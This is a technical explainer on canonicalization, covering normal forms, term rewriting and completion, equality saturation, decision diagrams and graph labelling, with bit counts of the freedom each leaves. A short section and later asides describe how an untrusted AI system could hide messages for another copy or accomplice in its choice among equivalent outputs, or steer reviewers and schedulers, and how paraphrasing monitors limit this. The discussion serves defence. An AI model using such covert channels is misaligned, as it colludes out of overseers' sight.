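# Canonicalization in practice: normal forms, canonical graph labelling and reproducible builds

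## Equivalent outputs, canonical forms and the freedom they remove

Canonicalization converts data that has several equivalent forms into one agreed form. Text software does it so that an accented letter always ends up as the same bytes, and mathematicians do it to graphs and formulas. The usual reason is to compare objects. Once two objects are in the agreed form, a computer can tell whether they are equivalent by checking whether they are identical, which is often much easier. Canonicalization also discards the producer's choice among the equivalent forms. This hardly matters when everyone trusts the producer, but it can be the main reason to canonicalize when they don't.

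An unordered list of ten different names can be written in 10! = 3,628,800 ways, because any of the ten can come first, any of the remaining nine second, and so on. This freedom is usually measured in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of the number of options, so a yes-or-no choice is one bit. Since log₂ 3,628,800 is about 21.8, the writer has slightly less freedom than 22 yes-or-no choices would give. If two of the names are identical, swapping them changes nothing, so the number of ways halves and the freedom drops to about 20.8 bits.

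Those bits can hold a message. The writer and an accomplice number the orders from 0 to 3,628,799. The first name on the list selects one of ten blocks of 362,880 orders, the second selects one of nine blocks of 40,320 within it, and so on. There are only 456,976 four-letter strings, so the writer can encode any four-letter word in the order of the guests, and the guest list is still correct. The program gifshuffle hides messages in GIF images in the same way, by reordering an image's colour table without visibly changing the picture. According to *The Gifshuffle Home Page*, a table of 256 colours has room for up to 1683 bits, or 210 bytes.

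Sorting the ten guests alphabetically turns all 3,628,800 possible lists into the same list. The writer then has no choice of order, so the order can carry log₂ 1 = 0 bits of information.

### Equivalence relations and canonical forms

An equivalence relation defines which objects count as the same for a given purpose. It must be reflexive (everything is equivalent to itself), symmetric (if x is equivalent to y, then y is to x) and transitive (if x is equivalent to y and y to z, then x is to z). It divides the objects into separate classes, and a canonical form is the single representative chosen from a class. *Complexity Classes of Equivalence Problems Revisited* (Fortnow and Grochow, 2009) opens with the example of sorting, where two lists contain the same set of numbers if they are identical once sorted.

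A canonicalization is a computation c that meets two conditions:

- c(x) is equivalent to x;
- c(x) = c(y) exactly when x and y are equivalent.

Both conditions are necessary. A program that always returned an empty list would give equivalent lists the same output, but it would lose their contents. Together the conditions imply that c is idempotent, meaning that applying it a second time changes nothing. Since c(x) is equivalent to x, c must give the same output for both, so c(c(x)) = c(x). Real implementations are sometimes not idempotent. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Normalization*, in versions 3.0 to 4.0.1 of Unicode, the standard that gives each character its number, a few exceptional strings needed two passes before they stopped changing.

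The choice of representative for a class is mostly a matter of convenience. Reverse alphabetical order would work just as well for the guests, as long as everybody used it. *Practical Graph Isomorphism* reports that most graph-labelling programs choose a representative that is easy to compute rather than easy to define. The Unicode Consortium likewise promises only that equivalent strings will share the same canonical order for the marks on a letter, not that this order is linguistically correct for any script.

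Testing whether two objects are equivalent can be much easier than computing a canonical representative, as an example from Fortnow and Grochow shows. Fix an odd number N with at least two different prime factors, and call x and y equivalent if x² and y² leave the same remainder on division by N. Testing a pair only takes comparing two remainders. With N = 15, the squares of 1, 4, 11 and 14 all leave remainder 1, so a canonicalization c has to send all four numbers to the same one, say 1. Since 4² − 1² = (4 − 1)(4 + 1) is a multiple of 15 but neither bracket is, 4 − 1 = 3 must share a factor with 15. In general, comparing a random x with c(x) reveals a factor of N at least half the time. A fast canonicalization would therefore give a fast way to factor integers, and nobody is known to have one.

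When full canonicalization is infeasible or takes too much work, engineers use a normaliser, which maps some, but not all, equivalent objects to the same output. A program that only moves the alphabetically first guest to the top of the list is a normaliser. It maps each group of ten lists to one output, leaving 362,880 possible outputs, or 18.5 bits. The freedom left after such a step is the residual freedom. Terminology varies across fields. Fortnow and Grochow treat "normal form" and "canonical form" as synonyms, whereas in rewriting theory a normal form is only an expression to which no rewrite rule applies, and one expression may have several normal forms.

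### Choosing the relation

Canonicalization requires first deciding what counts as the same, which depends on the purpose. The order of names matters in race results but not in a guest list. Unicode therefore defines two equivalence relations. Canonical equivalence joins different encodings of the same character, such as Ç as a single code and Ç as a C followed by a cedilla. Compatibility equivalence also joins characters that may look different, such as a superscript 9 and an ordinary 9, so compatibility normalization turns 2⁹ into 29. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) warns against applying compatibility normalization "blindly" to arbitrary text, but the Consortium prefers it for identifiers, especially where security is a concern.

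The natural equivalence relation for programs is "behaves the same", but it is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle it for every pair of programs. No algorithm c can canonicalize programs under it either, because running c on both programs and comparing the results would settle the question. In *Levels of Binary Equivalence for the Comparison of Binaries from Alternative Builds*, Dietrich, White and colleagues (2024) therefore look for narrower relations, which never equate binaries that behave differently but miss some that behave alike. A relation that ignores the order of methods in a Java class can still equate binaries that behave differently if the program lists its own methods while running and relies on their order. Dietrich and colleagues count that as misuse of the language and accept the risk.

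Dietrich and colleagues point out that equivalence is not transitive if it is defined as a distance between binaries that stays within a threshold. Suppose two binaries count as equivalent when they differ in at most five bytes. If A and B differ in five bytes, and B and C differ in five others, then A and C differ in ten. The rule therefore doesn't sort binaries into classes from which to choose a representative, and an attacker can use a series of tolerated edits to take a binary as far from the original as they like.

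### Deterministic and canonical

A process is deterministic if the same input always gives the same output. It is canonical if all *equivalent* inputs give the same output, which is a much stronger requirement. People confuse the two often enough to cause problems.

Ordinary compilers may not be deterministic. Microsoft's .NET compiler by default adds a timestamp and a randomly generated identifier to its output, so two runs on the same files produce different binaries. Microsoft's *-deterministic* describes an option that removes this variation, so that identical inputs produce byte-for-byte identical output. It lists the binary contents of every source file among the inputs.

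Two source files can define the same class with the same two methods, Add and Report, but in opposite orders. The programs do the same thing, but the guarantee doesn't cover them because the files differ as strings of bytes. The compiler writes the methods out in the order in which it meets them, so each file compiles to the same binary every time, but the two binaries differ. Compilation is deterministic, but it preserves the author's choice of order. With ten such methods, that choice can carry 21.8 bits into the binary, the same number as in the guest list example.

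Compilers erase some differences between equivalent programs, which makes them normalisers, and research on mutation testing has measured how well they do this. In mutation testing, engineers make small changes to a program and see whether its tests fail. A change that leaves the program's behaviour alone gives an "equivalent mutant", which no test can catch. Kintis, Papadakis and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Trivial Mutant Equivalences via Compiler Optimisations*, took mutants already known to be equivalent and compared their compiled code with that of the original. About 30% of the C mutants and 54% of the Java mutants compiled to identical code. Each mutant contained a single small edit, so the differences introduced by rewriting a whole program would presumably survive compilation more often. Straubinger, Degenhart and Fraser (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Manually Created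 Equivalent Mutants*, also find that automatic methods of this kind catch the most trivial cases and miss the complex ones. Human inspection is also unreliable, since nearly two-thirds of the players in their data, which came from a testing game used in university courses, could not accurately identify equivalent mutants.

Determinism can also guarantee less than it seems to, because the input includes things that few people think of as input. Protocol Buffers, or Protobuf, is Google's format for turning structured records into bytes. Protobuf's *Proto Serialization Is Not Canonical* warns against using those bytes as a fingerprint of the record, as many programmers would like to do. The same record can give different bytes after a change to its schema (the description of its fields), the application, the build flags or the Protobuf library. Some of this variation is deliberate. In some configurations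 the maintainers scramble the order of fields so that other programmers won't rely on it, which leaves room for later optimisations.

### Where the choice can disappear

Somebody can remove the choice among equivalent forms of an artifact, such as a binary, a data file or a proof, at three points between its producer and its recipient. The recipient has to trust something different in each case.

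The producer can follow a fixed procedure that others can repeat, as in reproducible builds. Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if any party with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate bit-by-bit identical copies. The recipient then need not take the producer's word, provided somebody has actually repeated the build. The recipient must still trust that the repeat was independent, because the inference assumes, as Dietrich and colleagues note, that an attacker is unlikely to have compromised both builds. The procedure also needs scrutiny, because under this definition the authors or distributors specify the relevant attributes of the environment. Often they also write the source, so a producer who wants room for choice can look for it there, for instance in the order of methods.

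Alternatively, the recipient can rewrite whatever arrives. Sorting the guest list on receipt works whether the writer is careless or hostile, but the recipient must then trust the rewriting program. Sharma, Baudry and Monperrus (2025), in *Canonicalization for Unreproducible Builds in Java*, treat such rewriting as one remedy for builds that come out different, alongside fixing the original build and fixing the rebuild. Their example is an artifact that contains details of the operating system or the user who built it, which don't affect what the software does. If the rewriting program also removes a difference that matters, builds that really do differ will pass as the same. A digital signature on the original bytes is also no longer valid for the rewritten file, and anyone downstream who uses the original copy is not protected.

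The remaining option is a checker that rejects anything not already canonical. Because c is idempotent, the test is whether c(x) = x, and the Unicode Consortium defines its test for normalised text this way. Checking this often takes less work than computing c(x). Sorting ten names by comparing pairs takes at least 22 comparisons in the worst case, because each comparison yields at most one bit and identifying the correct order takes about 21.8 bits. Confirming that ten names are already in order takes nine comparisons. The producer therefore does the harder computation, and the recipient has to trust only a small checker and the rule it enforces.

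A rule is much weaker if nothing checks that it was followed. CBOR is a compact binary data format in which a map, a collection of labelled entries, can list its entries in any order. Bormann (2025), in *CBOR Common Deterministic Encoding (CDE)*, a draft for an internet standards body, sets out rules that fix this order, among other things, and notes that for most uses the encoder must follow the rules and the decoder must check that it did. However, a strict decoder also rejects harmless data from software that never applied the rules.

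### Why it matters for an untrusted AI system

An AI system that writes data, code or proofs for people who do not fully trust it can, like any other producer, exploit a free choice among equivalent outputs in two ways. It can use the choice to pass information to another copy of itself or to an outside accomplice, as in the guest list, even though nothing in the output is wrong. It can also use the choice to influence what happens next. Order affects the outcome if a scheduler runs jobs in the order listed, or if a tired reviewer reads only the first three of ten findings.

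Sorting the jobs by name on receipt prevents both, but a system that also chooses the job names can still steer by choosing ones that sort to the top.

Sorting also doesn't remove choices between outputs that aren't equivalent. Suppose the system must select ten of a hundred files for inspection, and any ten would be acceptable. There are about 17.3 trillion possible selections, or 44 bits, and sorting removes none of them because lists with different contents are not equivalent. Conversation between AI agents has the same limit, according to *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (2024). A monitor that paraphrases each message removes the choice of wording, but the agents still choose what to mean, and even under ideal paraphrasing they can hide up to the entropy of that choice. Entropy equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of options when all are equally likely, and is smaller otherwise,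 so the 44 bits are an upper limit.

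## Rewriting an expression to its normal form

Guest lists with the same names differ only in order, so sorting is enough to canonicalize them. Formulas can be equivalent in many other ways. For example, a·1 equals a, and (a·b)·c equals a·(b·c). The standard way to canonicalize formulas is term rewriting, which turns such equations into one-way rules and applies them until no rule fits. The result is called a normal form. Equivalent formulas always reach the same normal form if the rules are terminating and confluent.

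### Rules, termination and confluence

A rewrite rule l → r consists of two patterns, in which letters such as x and y stand for any expression. In a rewrite step, a program finds a part of the expression that matches the left side and replaces it with the right side, filling in whatever the letters stood for. For example, the rule x·1 → x drops a factor of 1, and the rule (x·y)·z → x·(y·z) moves brackets to the right. In ((a·b)·1)·c, the part (a·b)·1 matches the left side of the first rule with x = a·b. Replacing it gives (a·b)·c, which the second rule turns into a·(b·c). Neither rule applies to this expression.

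A set of rules terminates if no sequence of steps can go on for ever. The usual proof assigns a positive whole number to every expression and shows that each step lowers it. Positive whole numbers can't fall for ever, so rewriting must stop. In this example, every letter and every 1 counts as 1, and a product counts as twice its left factor plus its right factor. If x, y and z count as p, q and r, the first rule lowers 2p + 1 to p, and the second lowers 4p + 2q + r to 2p + 2q + r. The steps above lower the count from 15 to 7 and then to 5.

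Termination can be very hard to prove, even for short rules. Amadio (2025), in *Operational methods in semantics*, gives the example of a rule that halves an even number n and replaces an odd n above 1 with 3n + 1. He describes its termination as a long-standing open problem.

Termination guarantees that rewriting stops, but the result can depend on the order in which the program applies the rules. In the example, the program could have moved the brackets first, from ((a·b)·1)·c to (a·b)·(1·c) and then to a·(b·(1·c)). No rule applies to that last expression, because the first rule only removes a 1 from the right of a product. So the same expression has two normal forms, and the rules are not confluent.

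Rules are confluent if, whenever an expression can be rewritten to both p and q in any number of steps, p and q can be rewritten to a common expression. Under confluent rules, no expression has two different normal forms, because normal forms cannot be rewritten any further and so could not reach a common expression. If the rules also terminate, every expression has at least one normal form, and therefore exactly one.

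Termination and confluence make the normal form a canonical form. If two expressions are equal under the equations, a chain of rewriting steps connects them, some forwards and some backwards. Wherever the chain forks from a common ancestor, confluence lets us replace the fork with steps that meet at a common descendant. Repeating this gives the two original expressions a common descendant, so they have the same normal form.

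Confluence is hard to check directly because it concerns rewrite sequences of any length. Local confluence requires only that p and q can meet when each is one step from the starting expression. By Newman's lemma, a terminating system is confluent if it is locally confluent. Suppose that t rewrites to p through a first step to u, and to q through a first step to v. By local confluence, u and v can both reach some d. Because the system terminates, we can assume by induction that any two descendants of u can meet, and likewise for v. Then p and d, which both come from u, can meet at some e. Both e and q come from v, so they can also meet, which gives p and q a common descendant.

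Newman's lemma can fail when rewriting doesn't terminate. In an example from Amadio, any whole number can be rewritten to the next one, an even number can also be rewritten to the letter a, and an odd number to b. Any two single steps from the same number can be continued to a common result. From 4, one step leads to a and another to 5, but 5 can still reach a through 6. However, 4 can also reach b through 5, and a and b have no common result because neither can be rewritten further. *A Modular Lean 4 Framework for Confluence and Strong Normalization* (2025) contains one of several computer-checked proofs of the lemma, in a 10,367-line library for the proof assistant Lean.

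### A worked example

The rules ab → c and bc → d rewrite strings of the letters a, b, c and d. Both rules shorten the string, so rewriting terminates. The first rule rewrites abc to cc, and the second rewrites it to ad. No rule applies to cc or ad, so abc has two normal forms.

This happens because ab and bc overlap in the letter b. The two results of the overlap, cc and ad, are a critical pair. Rules that act on separate parts of a string can't cause this problem, because applying them in either order gives the same result. In abbc, for instance, both orders lead to cd. So testing a terminating system for confluence only requires examining the overlaps between left sides, and a finite set of rules has finitely many of them. *Rewrite Systems*, a survey of the field, credits this test to the computer scientist Donald Knuth.

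Five strings are equivalent to abc under these rules: abab, cab, ad, cc and abc itself. A producer who may supply any of them has log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of freedom. A program that always rewrites the leftmost match turns abab, abc and cab into cc but leaves ad unchanged. The program is deterministic, but the producer can still choose whether the output is cc or ad, so one bit of freedom remains.

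Adding a third rule, ad → cc, fixes this. The rule doesn't shorten the string, so proving termination requires a new measure. If a has weight 3 and every other letter has weight 2, then ab → c lowers the weight from 5 to 2, bc → d from 4 to 2, and ad → cc from 5 to 4. Two different two-letter left sides overlap only if one ends with the letter that begins the other. Only ab and bc do, so abc is still the only overlap, and it now rewrites to cc either directly or through ad. By Newman's lemma the system is confluent, so all five strings have the normal form cc, whatever order the rules are applied in.

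Reversing the new rule to cc → ad would also have resolved the overlap in abc, and that system terminates too, as giving c weight 3 and the other letters weight 2 shows. But it creates two new overlaps, because bcc now rewrites to dc or bad, and ccc to adc or cad, and no rule applies to any of these four results. Each pair needs its own rule, which may create further overlaps.

### Knuth–Bendix completion

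Knuth and Peter Bendix published a general version of this repair in 1970. The user supplies equations and a reduction order, which ranks expressions so that no sequence of them can keep getting smaller for ever, and so that replacing part of an expression with something smaller makes the whole smaller. The procedure turns each equation into a rule that replaces the larger side with the smaller. It then looks for critical pairs and rewrites both members of each pair as far as they will go. If the results differ, it makes a new rule out of them. It also simplifies old rules with new ones and drops any that become redundant. It finishes when both members of every critical pair rewrite to the same expression.

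The classic example is the group axioms. A group is a set with a product, a neutral element 1 and an inverse x⁻¹ for each x, and three equations define it: x·1 = x, x·x⁻¹ = 1 and (x·y)·z = x·(y·z). The expression (x·x⁻¹)·y fits the left sides of the second and third. One gives 1·y and the other gives x·(x⁻¹·y), so the two must be equal, which none of the axioms states outright. Continuing in this way, completion stops with ten rules:

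- x·1 → x and 1·x → x
- x·x⁻¹ → 1 and x⁻¹·x → 1
- x·(x⁻¹·y) → y and x⁻¹·(x·y) → y
- 1⁻¹ → 1 and (x⁻¹)⁻¹ → x
- (x·y)·z → x·(y·z)
- (x·y)⁻¹ → y⁻¹·x⁻¹

The second rule simplifies a·(b·(1·c)), where the earlier example got stuck. In a longer example, (a·b)⁻¹·a becomes (b⁻¹·a⁻¹)·a, then b⁻¹·(a⁻¹·a), then b⁻¹·1 and finally b⁻¹. An equation follows from the three axioms exactly when rewriting both sides gives the same normal form.

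Hirokawa, Middeldorp and colleagues (2018), in *Abstract Completion, Formalized*, distinguish two ways in which completion can fail. The first is an equation that the order cannot orient. The usual example is commutativity, x + y = y + x, because a rule made from it would apply to its own output forever.

The second is that the procedure may never finish. The single equation aba = bab, which describes braids of three strands, has no finite complete set of rules over the letters a and b, so completion keeps producing new rules forever. Sometimes the direction of one rule determines whether completion finishes. Amadio gives equations for addition in which s(x) means x + 1. Directing one of them as s(x + y) → x + s(y) leads to infinitely many further rules, but completion finishes with the reverse direction, x + s(y) → s(x + y).

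The sequence of the procedure's steps can also determine whether it succeeds. Hirokawa and colleagues give four equations, a = b, a = c, f(b) = b and f(a) = d, with an order that does not rank b against c. The procedure finds a complete system if it starts with a → b, but if it starts with a → c, it is left with c = b, which it can't turn into a rule. Users therefore have to choose orders carefully. The manual of a completion package for GAP, a computer algebra system, recommends a specific order of the generators for one standard group.

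When completion succeeds, the reduction order determines the result. Hirokawa and colleagues give a computer-checked proof of a theorem by Métivier that a given set of equations and order have only one fully simplified complete system, apart from the names of the variables. Two parties who agree on the equations and the order, and who both finish, therefore get the same rules and normal forms, whatever software they used.

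### Commutative operators, polynomials and simplifiers

Most practical systems handle commutativity separately. One method, ordered rewriting, swaps the arguments of a sum only when the result is smaller in a fixed order, so b + a becomes a + b but never changes back. A variant of completion that uses ordered rewriting does not fail when an equation cannot be turned into a one-way rule, but in general it guarantees unique normal forms only for expressions without variables.

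A simpler method removes the brackets from a sum, stores its terms as a list and sorts the list. This removes more freedom than sorting the guest list did. A sum of ten different letters, written with a two-argument plus sign, has 3,628,800 orders and 4,862 ways to place the brackets. Together these give about 17.6 billion versions, or 34 bits, and the brackets account for 12 of those bits.

Polynomials have a canonical form that builds on this. A program multiplies out all products, combines terms with the same powers and sorts the result, so (x + 1)·(x − 1) + 1 and x·x both become x². Lean's ring command handles equations of this kind, and *Anatomy of a Formal Proof* (2024) describes it as narrow in scope but very powerful within it. Multiplying out can make an expression much larger. The product (x₁ + y₁)·(x₂ + y₂)·… with twenty such factors is short, but its expanded form has 2²⁰, or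 1,048,576, terms. If the variables also satisfy other equations, computer algebra systems compute a Gröbner basis, a set of polynomial rules that serves the same purpose as a completed rewrite system.

Division is riskier to rewrite because the rule x/x → 1 is wrong when x is 0. In *Equality saturation theory exploration à la carte*, Pal, Saiki and colleagues (2026) use a guarded version that applies only if x isn't zero. They also warn that a single incorrect rule can make a whole system unsound.

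General simplifiers apply large collections of rules without guaranteeing a canonical result. The best-known one in Lean is the command simp, which tries to rewrite every part of an expression with theorems that library authors have marked for the purpose. According to *Growing Mathlib* (2025), simp accounts for about 14% of the time Lean spends compiling Mathlib, its main mathematical library. The collection of rules changes as the library grows, so the same command can later leave a different expression. According to *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (2026), Lean's reference manual therefore recommends using simp only where it finishes the proof of the current statement, so that no later step depends on the exact form it leaves. Authors can also give simp a fixed list of rules, but must then update the list by hand when the library changes.

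Rewriting can also bring expressions close to a canonical form and leave the remaining differences to another method. Leßmann, Henniger and colleagues (2026) did this in *Hashing Theorems Modulo Rewrites and Binder Permutation Enables Equivalence Search* to find duplicate theorems in Lean's libraries. One author may write "if n is positive, then if m divides n, then m ≤ n", and another may join the two conditions with "and" in the opposite order. Eight rules flatten such nesting. Leßmann and colleagues proved in Lean that the rules terminate and that the normal form is unique up to the names and order of its parts. Sorting doesn't settle that order because some parts refer to others, so the tool compares normal forms as graphs.

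Leßmann and colleagues ran the tool on 286,264 statements, which took about half an hour on an eight-processor server. It found 8,309 statements that duplicated another one. Lean's own test for equality by definition already accepted 76% of these duplicate pairs. After excluding some pairs, including those without independent proofs, they counted 1,747 redundant proofs.

The tool tests for a much narrower relation than logical equivalence. It doesn't match "not (A and B)" with "not A or not B", for example, so two statements that fail to match may still be equivalent. A match is much more reliable. For every matched pair, the tool builds a proof that the two statements are equivalent, without using the proof of either, and Lean's kernel, the small program that checks all Lean proofs, verifies it. An error in the rewriting code could therefore cause the tool to miss a duplicate, but not to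 report a false one. The recipient of an untrusted artifact could likewise check a proof instead of trusting the normaliser.

### Decision diagrams

Boolean formulas, which combine variables that are 0 or 1 with "and", "or" and "not", have a different kind of canonical form, the reduced ordered binary decision diagram. A program evaluates a formula by following a path through the diagram, testing one variable at a time. Each node names a variable and has two exits, one for 0 and one for 1, and every path ends at a final 0 or 1. In an ordered diagram, all paths test the variables in the same order. To reduce the diagram, a program keeps merging nodes that test the same variable and whose matching exits lead to the same places, and removing nodes whose two exits lead to the same place, until nothing changes.

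Randal Bryant showed in 1986 that each function has exactly one reduced diagram for a given variable order. This is because setting the first variable to 0 and then to 1 leaves two functions of the remaining variables, and by the same argument each of those has one reduced diagram. The first variable needs no node if the two functions are the same, and exactly one node, leading to their two diagrams, if they differ. Two formulas are therefore equivalent exactly when their diagrams under the same order are identical, and a formula that can never be true reduces to a single 0.

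The diagram is canonical only for a fixed order, and the order can greatly affect its size. For the formula "a₁ and b₁, or a₂ and b₂, or …, or a₁₀ and b₁₀", testing the variables pair by pair gives a diagram with 22 nodes, including the final 0 and 1, while testing all the a's before all the b's gives one with 2,048. Finding the best order is a hard problem, so engineers usually rely on heuristics.

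If the producer picks the variable order, a formula can have more than one reduced diagram. The diagram for "x₁ and x₂ and … and x₁₀" is a chain that tests the variables one after another, so the formula has 10! reduced diagrams, one for each order. The choice among them amounts to 21.8 bits, as it did for the guest list. A recipient can remove this choice by prescribing, say, alphabetical order, but the formula with ten pairs needs 2,048 nodes in that order.

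### Equality saturation

Ordinary rewriting discards the old expression at each step, so an early step can block a better one. *Pudding* (2026), which describes a compiler for memory chips that also compute, gives an example with majority gates. MAJ(x, y, z) returns the value that at least two of its inputs have, so MAJ(x, x, y) is just x. In MAJ(a, b, MAJ(a, c, c)), the inner gate therefore simplifies to c, leaving MAJ(a, b, c). But if the program first applies a regrouping rule, it gets MAJ(a, c, MAJ(a, b, c)), where no gate has a repeated input and the simplification no longer applies. Compilers have the same problem on a larger scale. According to *E-Path* (2026), applying the same optimisations in a different order can produce substantially different programs.

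Equality saturation avoids the problem by keeping every version in an e-graph, which groups expressions already found to be equal into classes. Each entry in a class is an operator applied to other classes, not to particular expressions, so a few entries can stand for many expressions. *Semantic foundations of equality saturation* (Suciu, Wang and Zhang, 2025) gives an example with seven nested uses of an operator f and the single equation f(x, x) = g(x, x). Any f can become a g, which makes 2⁷ = 128 equivalent expressions. The e-graph holds all of them in four classes with seven entries.

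Pal and colleagues describe the procedure as a loop. The program finds every place in the e-graph that matches the left side of a rule, adds the corresponding right side if it isn't there yet, and merges the two classes, without deleting anything. The e-graph is saturated when no rule adds anything new. In the last step, called extraction, the program picks the expression in the original expression's class with the lowest value under a cost function, which might count operations or estimate running time.

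Extraction can reintroduce arbitrary choice. If f and g have equal weight, all 128 expressions tie for the lowest total weight, and which one the program returns depends on details such as the order in which it visits the entries. A producer who controls those details can encode 7 bits in the choice. A fixed tie-breaking rule, such as taking the alphabetically first of the tied expressions, prevents this.

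Finding the best expression in an e-graph can itself be hard. Suppose two parts of a program can each be computed separately in 3 steps, or can both use one shared result that takes 4 steps. Choosing the shorter option for each part takes 6 steps in total, while sharing takes 4. *e-boost* (2025) points out that choosing the locally best entry in each class can therefore miss the best overall solution, and that the exact problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. *Efficient Extraction for Effectful E-Graphs* (2026) translates a version of the problem, for programs with side effects, into a logic problem for a general solver, but the size of that logic problem can grow with the fifth power of the e-graph's size. Two heuristics that both do reasonably well may return different expressions from the same e-graph.

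The direction of the rules also matters. Suppose the only rule is a → b and extraction ranks a ahead of b. Starting from a, the e-graph contains both a and b, and extraction returns a. Starting from b, it contains only b, and extraction returns b, although the two are equivalent. Suciu and colleagues prove that this can't happen if both sides of every rule contain the same variables and the program applies each rule in both directions. A saturated e-graph then contains exactly the expressions equivalent to the starting one, and exact extraction with a fixed tie-breaking rule would return a canonical form.

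### Limits and termination

That guarantee requires saturation, which Pal and colleagues call rare in practice. Programs usually stop at a limit on time, number of rounds or e-graph size. A time limit can even make the procedure nondeterministic, because a busier computer gets less done before the limit. Limits on rounds or size avoid this, but two equivalent inputs can still give different outputs if the program stops before either e-graph contains the other's cheapest expression.

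Addition alone can make the number of entries grow exponentially. In *Associativity and Commutativity in Equality Saturation*, Rosin, Ullrich and Hack (2026) prove that for a sum of n different variables, the rules for reordering and regrouping produce 2ⁿ − 1 classes, one for each non-empty subset of the variables, and 3ⁿ − 2ⁿ⁺¹ + n + 1 entries. Ten variables need 57,012 entries, far fewer than the 17.6 billion ways of writing the sum, but twenty need about 3.5 billion.

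Other rules never saturate. Rosin and colleagues start from a·0, using the rule for regrouping products and the equation x·0 = 0. Since a·0 equals 0, replacing the 0 in a·0 with a·0 gives a·(a·0), which regroups to (a·a)·0. The same steps then produce (a·(a·a))·0, and so on.

Their remedy is to store a sum or product as an unordered collection of its terms, which, like sorting, removes the need for rules that reorder and regroup. The sum of n variables then takes a number of entries proportional to n, and a·0 saturates at once. But the pattern x + (−x) no longer matches a + b + −(a + b), because x can stand for only a single term of the collection, not for a and b together. For some sets of rules, the e-graph still grows exponentially.

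Whether saturation will happen is impossible to predict in general. Suciu and colleagues proved three results on this in 2025, partly by writing rules that imitate an arbitrary computer program, so that the e-graph stays finite exactly when the program halts:

- For a given set of rules and a given starting expression, no algorithm can always decide whether equality saturation stops. If it does stop, running it will show this eventually.
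- Deciding whether a set of rules stops for every starting expression is harder still. No search, however long, is guaranteed to confirm either a yes or a no.
- Deciding whether it stops for every starting e-graph, which may already contain equalities, is also impossible in general. Exactly how hard this is remains open.

They also give a condition, weak term acyclicity, which a program can check from the rules alone and which guarantees that saturation stops from any starting e-graph. The condition comes from database theory, where a similar test shows that a procedure for filling in missing records will finish. The regrouping rule can't satisfy it, because regrouping alone can generate the endless series above if an e-graph already has a·0 and 0 in the same class. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to any set of rules that contains ordinary regrouping.

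## Canonical labelling of graphs

The tool that finds duplicate theorems in Lean's libraries compares graphs in its last step. A graph is a set of points (vertices), some pairs of which are joined by lines (edges). A program stores a graph by numbering the vertices and listing the pairs joined by an edge. The numbering is usually arbitrary, so the same graph can be stored as many different files.

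Two graphs are isomorphic if renumbering the vertices of one turns it into the other. Isomorphism is the equivalence relation here, and a canonical labelling numbers the vertices of each graph so that isomorphic graphs become identical. Sorting the vertices by their number of neighbours does not always determine such a numbering, because vertices can tie, and in some graphs they all do.

### How much freedom a numbering gives

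A graph G with n vertices has n! numberings. Two numberings produce the same edges exactly when an automorphism, a relabelling that leaves the edges unchanged, turns one into the other. Each distinct labelled version of G therefore comes from |Aut(G)| numberings, where |Aut(G)| is the number of automorphisms, so there are n!/|Aut(G)| such versions.

The 6-cycle, six vertices in a ring, has 12 automorphisms: six rotations, each with or without a reflection. It therefore has 720/12 = 60 labelled versions, and the choice among them can carry 5.9 bits. The only other graph on six vertices in which every vertex has exactly two neighbours is a pair of separate triangles. Permuting the corners of each triangle (6 × 6 ways) and swapping the triangles (2 ways) gives 72 automorphisms, hence 10 labelled versions. A producer who may supply any such graph has 70 options, or 6.1 bits. Canonical labelling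 reduces these to two, or one bit.

A 20-vertex graph without symmetry has 20! labelled versions, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, so choosing one can encode about 61 bits. If any graph on 20 vertices is acceptable, the producer can choose whether to draw an edge between each of the 190 pairs of vertices, which gives 190 bits in total, including the choice of labelling. Canonical labelling removes about 61 of these bits and leaves about 129.

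A file can list the ring's six edges in any order, with either end of each edge first. This gives 6! × 2⁶ = 46,080 ways to write the same numbered graph, or 15.5 bits of freedom. A program that relabels the vertices must therefore also put the ends of each edge in a fixed order and sort the list of edges.

### Colour refinement

The best-known labelling program is nauty, which Brendan McKay began in the late 1970s. Adolfo Piperno's Traces is a newer program in the same package. Both use individualization–refinement, a method that *Practical graph isomorphism, II* (McKay and Piperno, 2013) traces to work by Parris and Read in 1969. Refinement sorts the vertices into colour groups as far as local information allows. If a group still has several vertices, individualization gives one of them its own colour.

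Refinement starts with all vertices the same colour, unless the user supplies colours to mark vertices of different kinds. The vertices of one colour form a cell. The program picks a cell, counts how many neighbours each vertex has in it, and splits every cell whose members have different counts. It repeats this until no choice of cell causes a split. The colouring is then equitable, meaning any two vertices of the same colour have the same number of neighbours of each colour.

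In the path a–b–c–d–e, the two ends have one neighbour each and the other vertices have two, so the first round gives the cells {a, e} and {b, c, d}. Next, b and d each have a neighbour among the ends and c has none, so c gets its own cell. The resulting cells, {a, e}, {b, d} and {c}, do not split further.

The splitting rules also order the colours, for instance by putting vertices with fewer neighbours first. The rules never use the vertex numbers, so isomorphic graphs get matching colourings however their vertices are numbered. If every vertex has its own colour at the end, the order of the colours is a canonical labelling. In the path, a and e still share a colour, and no rule of this kind could separate them, because reversing the path swaps them.

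Refinement can also fail to separate non-isomorphic graphs. Every vertex has two neighbours in both the 6-cycle and the graph of two disjoint triangles, so the colouring with a single colour is already equitable. Refinement stops at once and leaves one cell of six vertices in each graph.

Fixing one vertex distinguishes a ring of six vertices from two separate triangles. If the ring is numbered from 1 to 6 and vertex 1 gets its own colour, its neighbours 2 and 6 split off from the rest, then 3 and 5, which leaves 4 alone. The cells have sizes 1, 2, 2 and 1. In the two triangles, the neighbours of the fixed vertex split off, but the other triangle stays together because it has no edges to the first, so the cells have sizes 1, 2 and 3. All vertices within each graph are alike, so a different starting vertex would give the same sizes for that graph. The two graphs therefore can't be isomorphic.

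A stronger refinement that counts triangles would have told the graphs apart immediately, because no vertex of the ring lies on a triangle and each vertex of the other graph lies on one. McKay and Piperno recommend such counts for some difficult graphs, and nauty includes a small library of them. The user has to choose one, which takes skill, and the extra counting slows down every refinement.

### The search tree

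When refinement leaves a cell with several vertices, the program chooses one such cell, called the target cell, and tries each of its vertices in turn. Trying only the lowest-numbered vertex would make the result depend on the input's numbering. In each trial, the program gives one vertex its own colour and refines again. If any cell still has several vertices, the program chooses another target cell and branches again.

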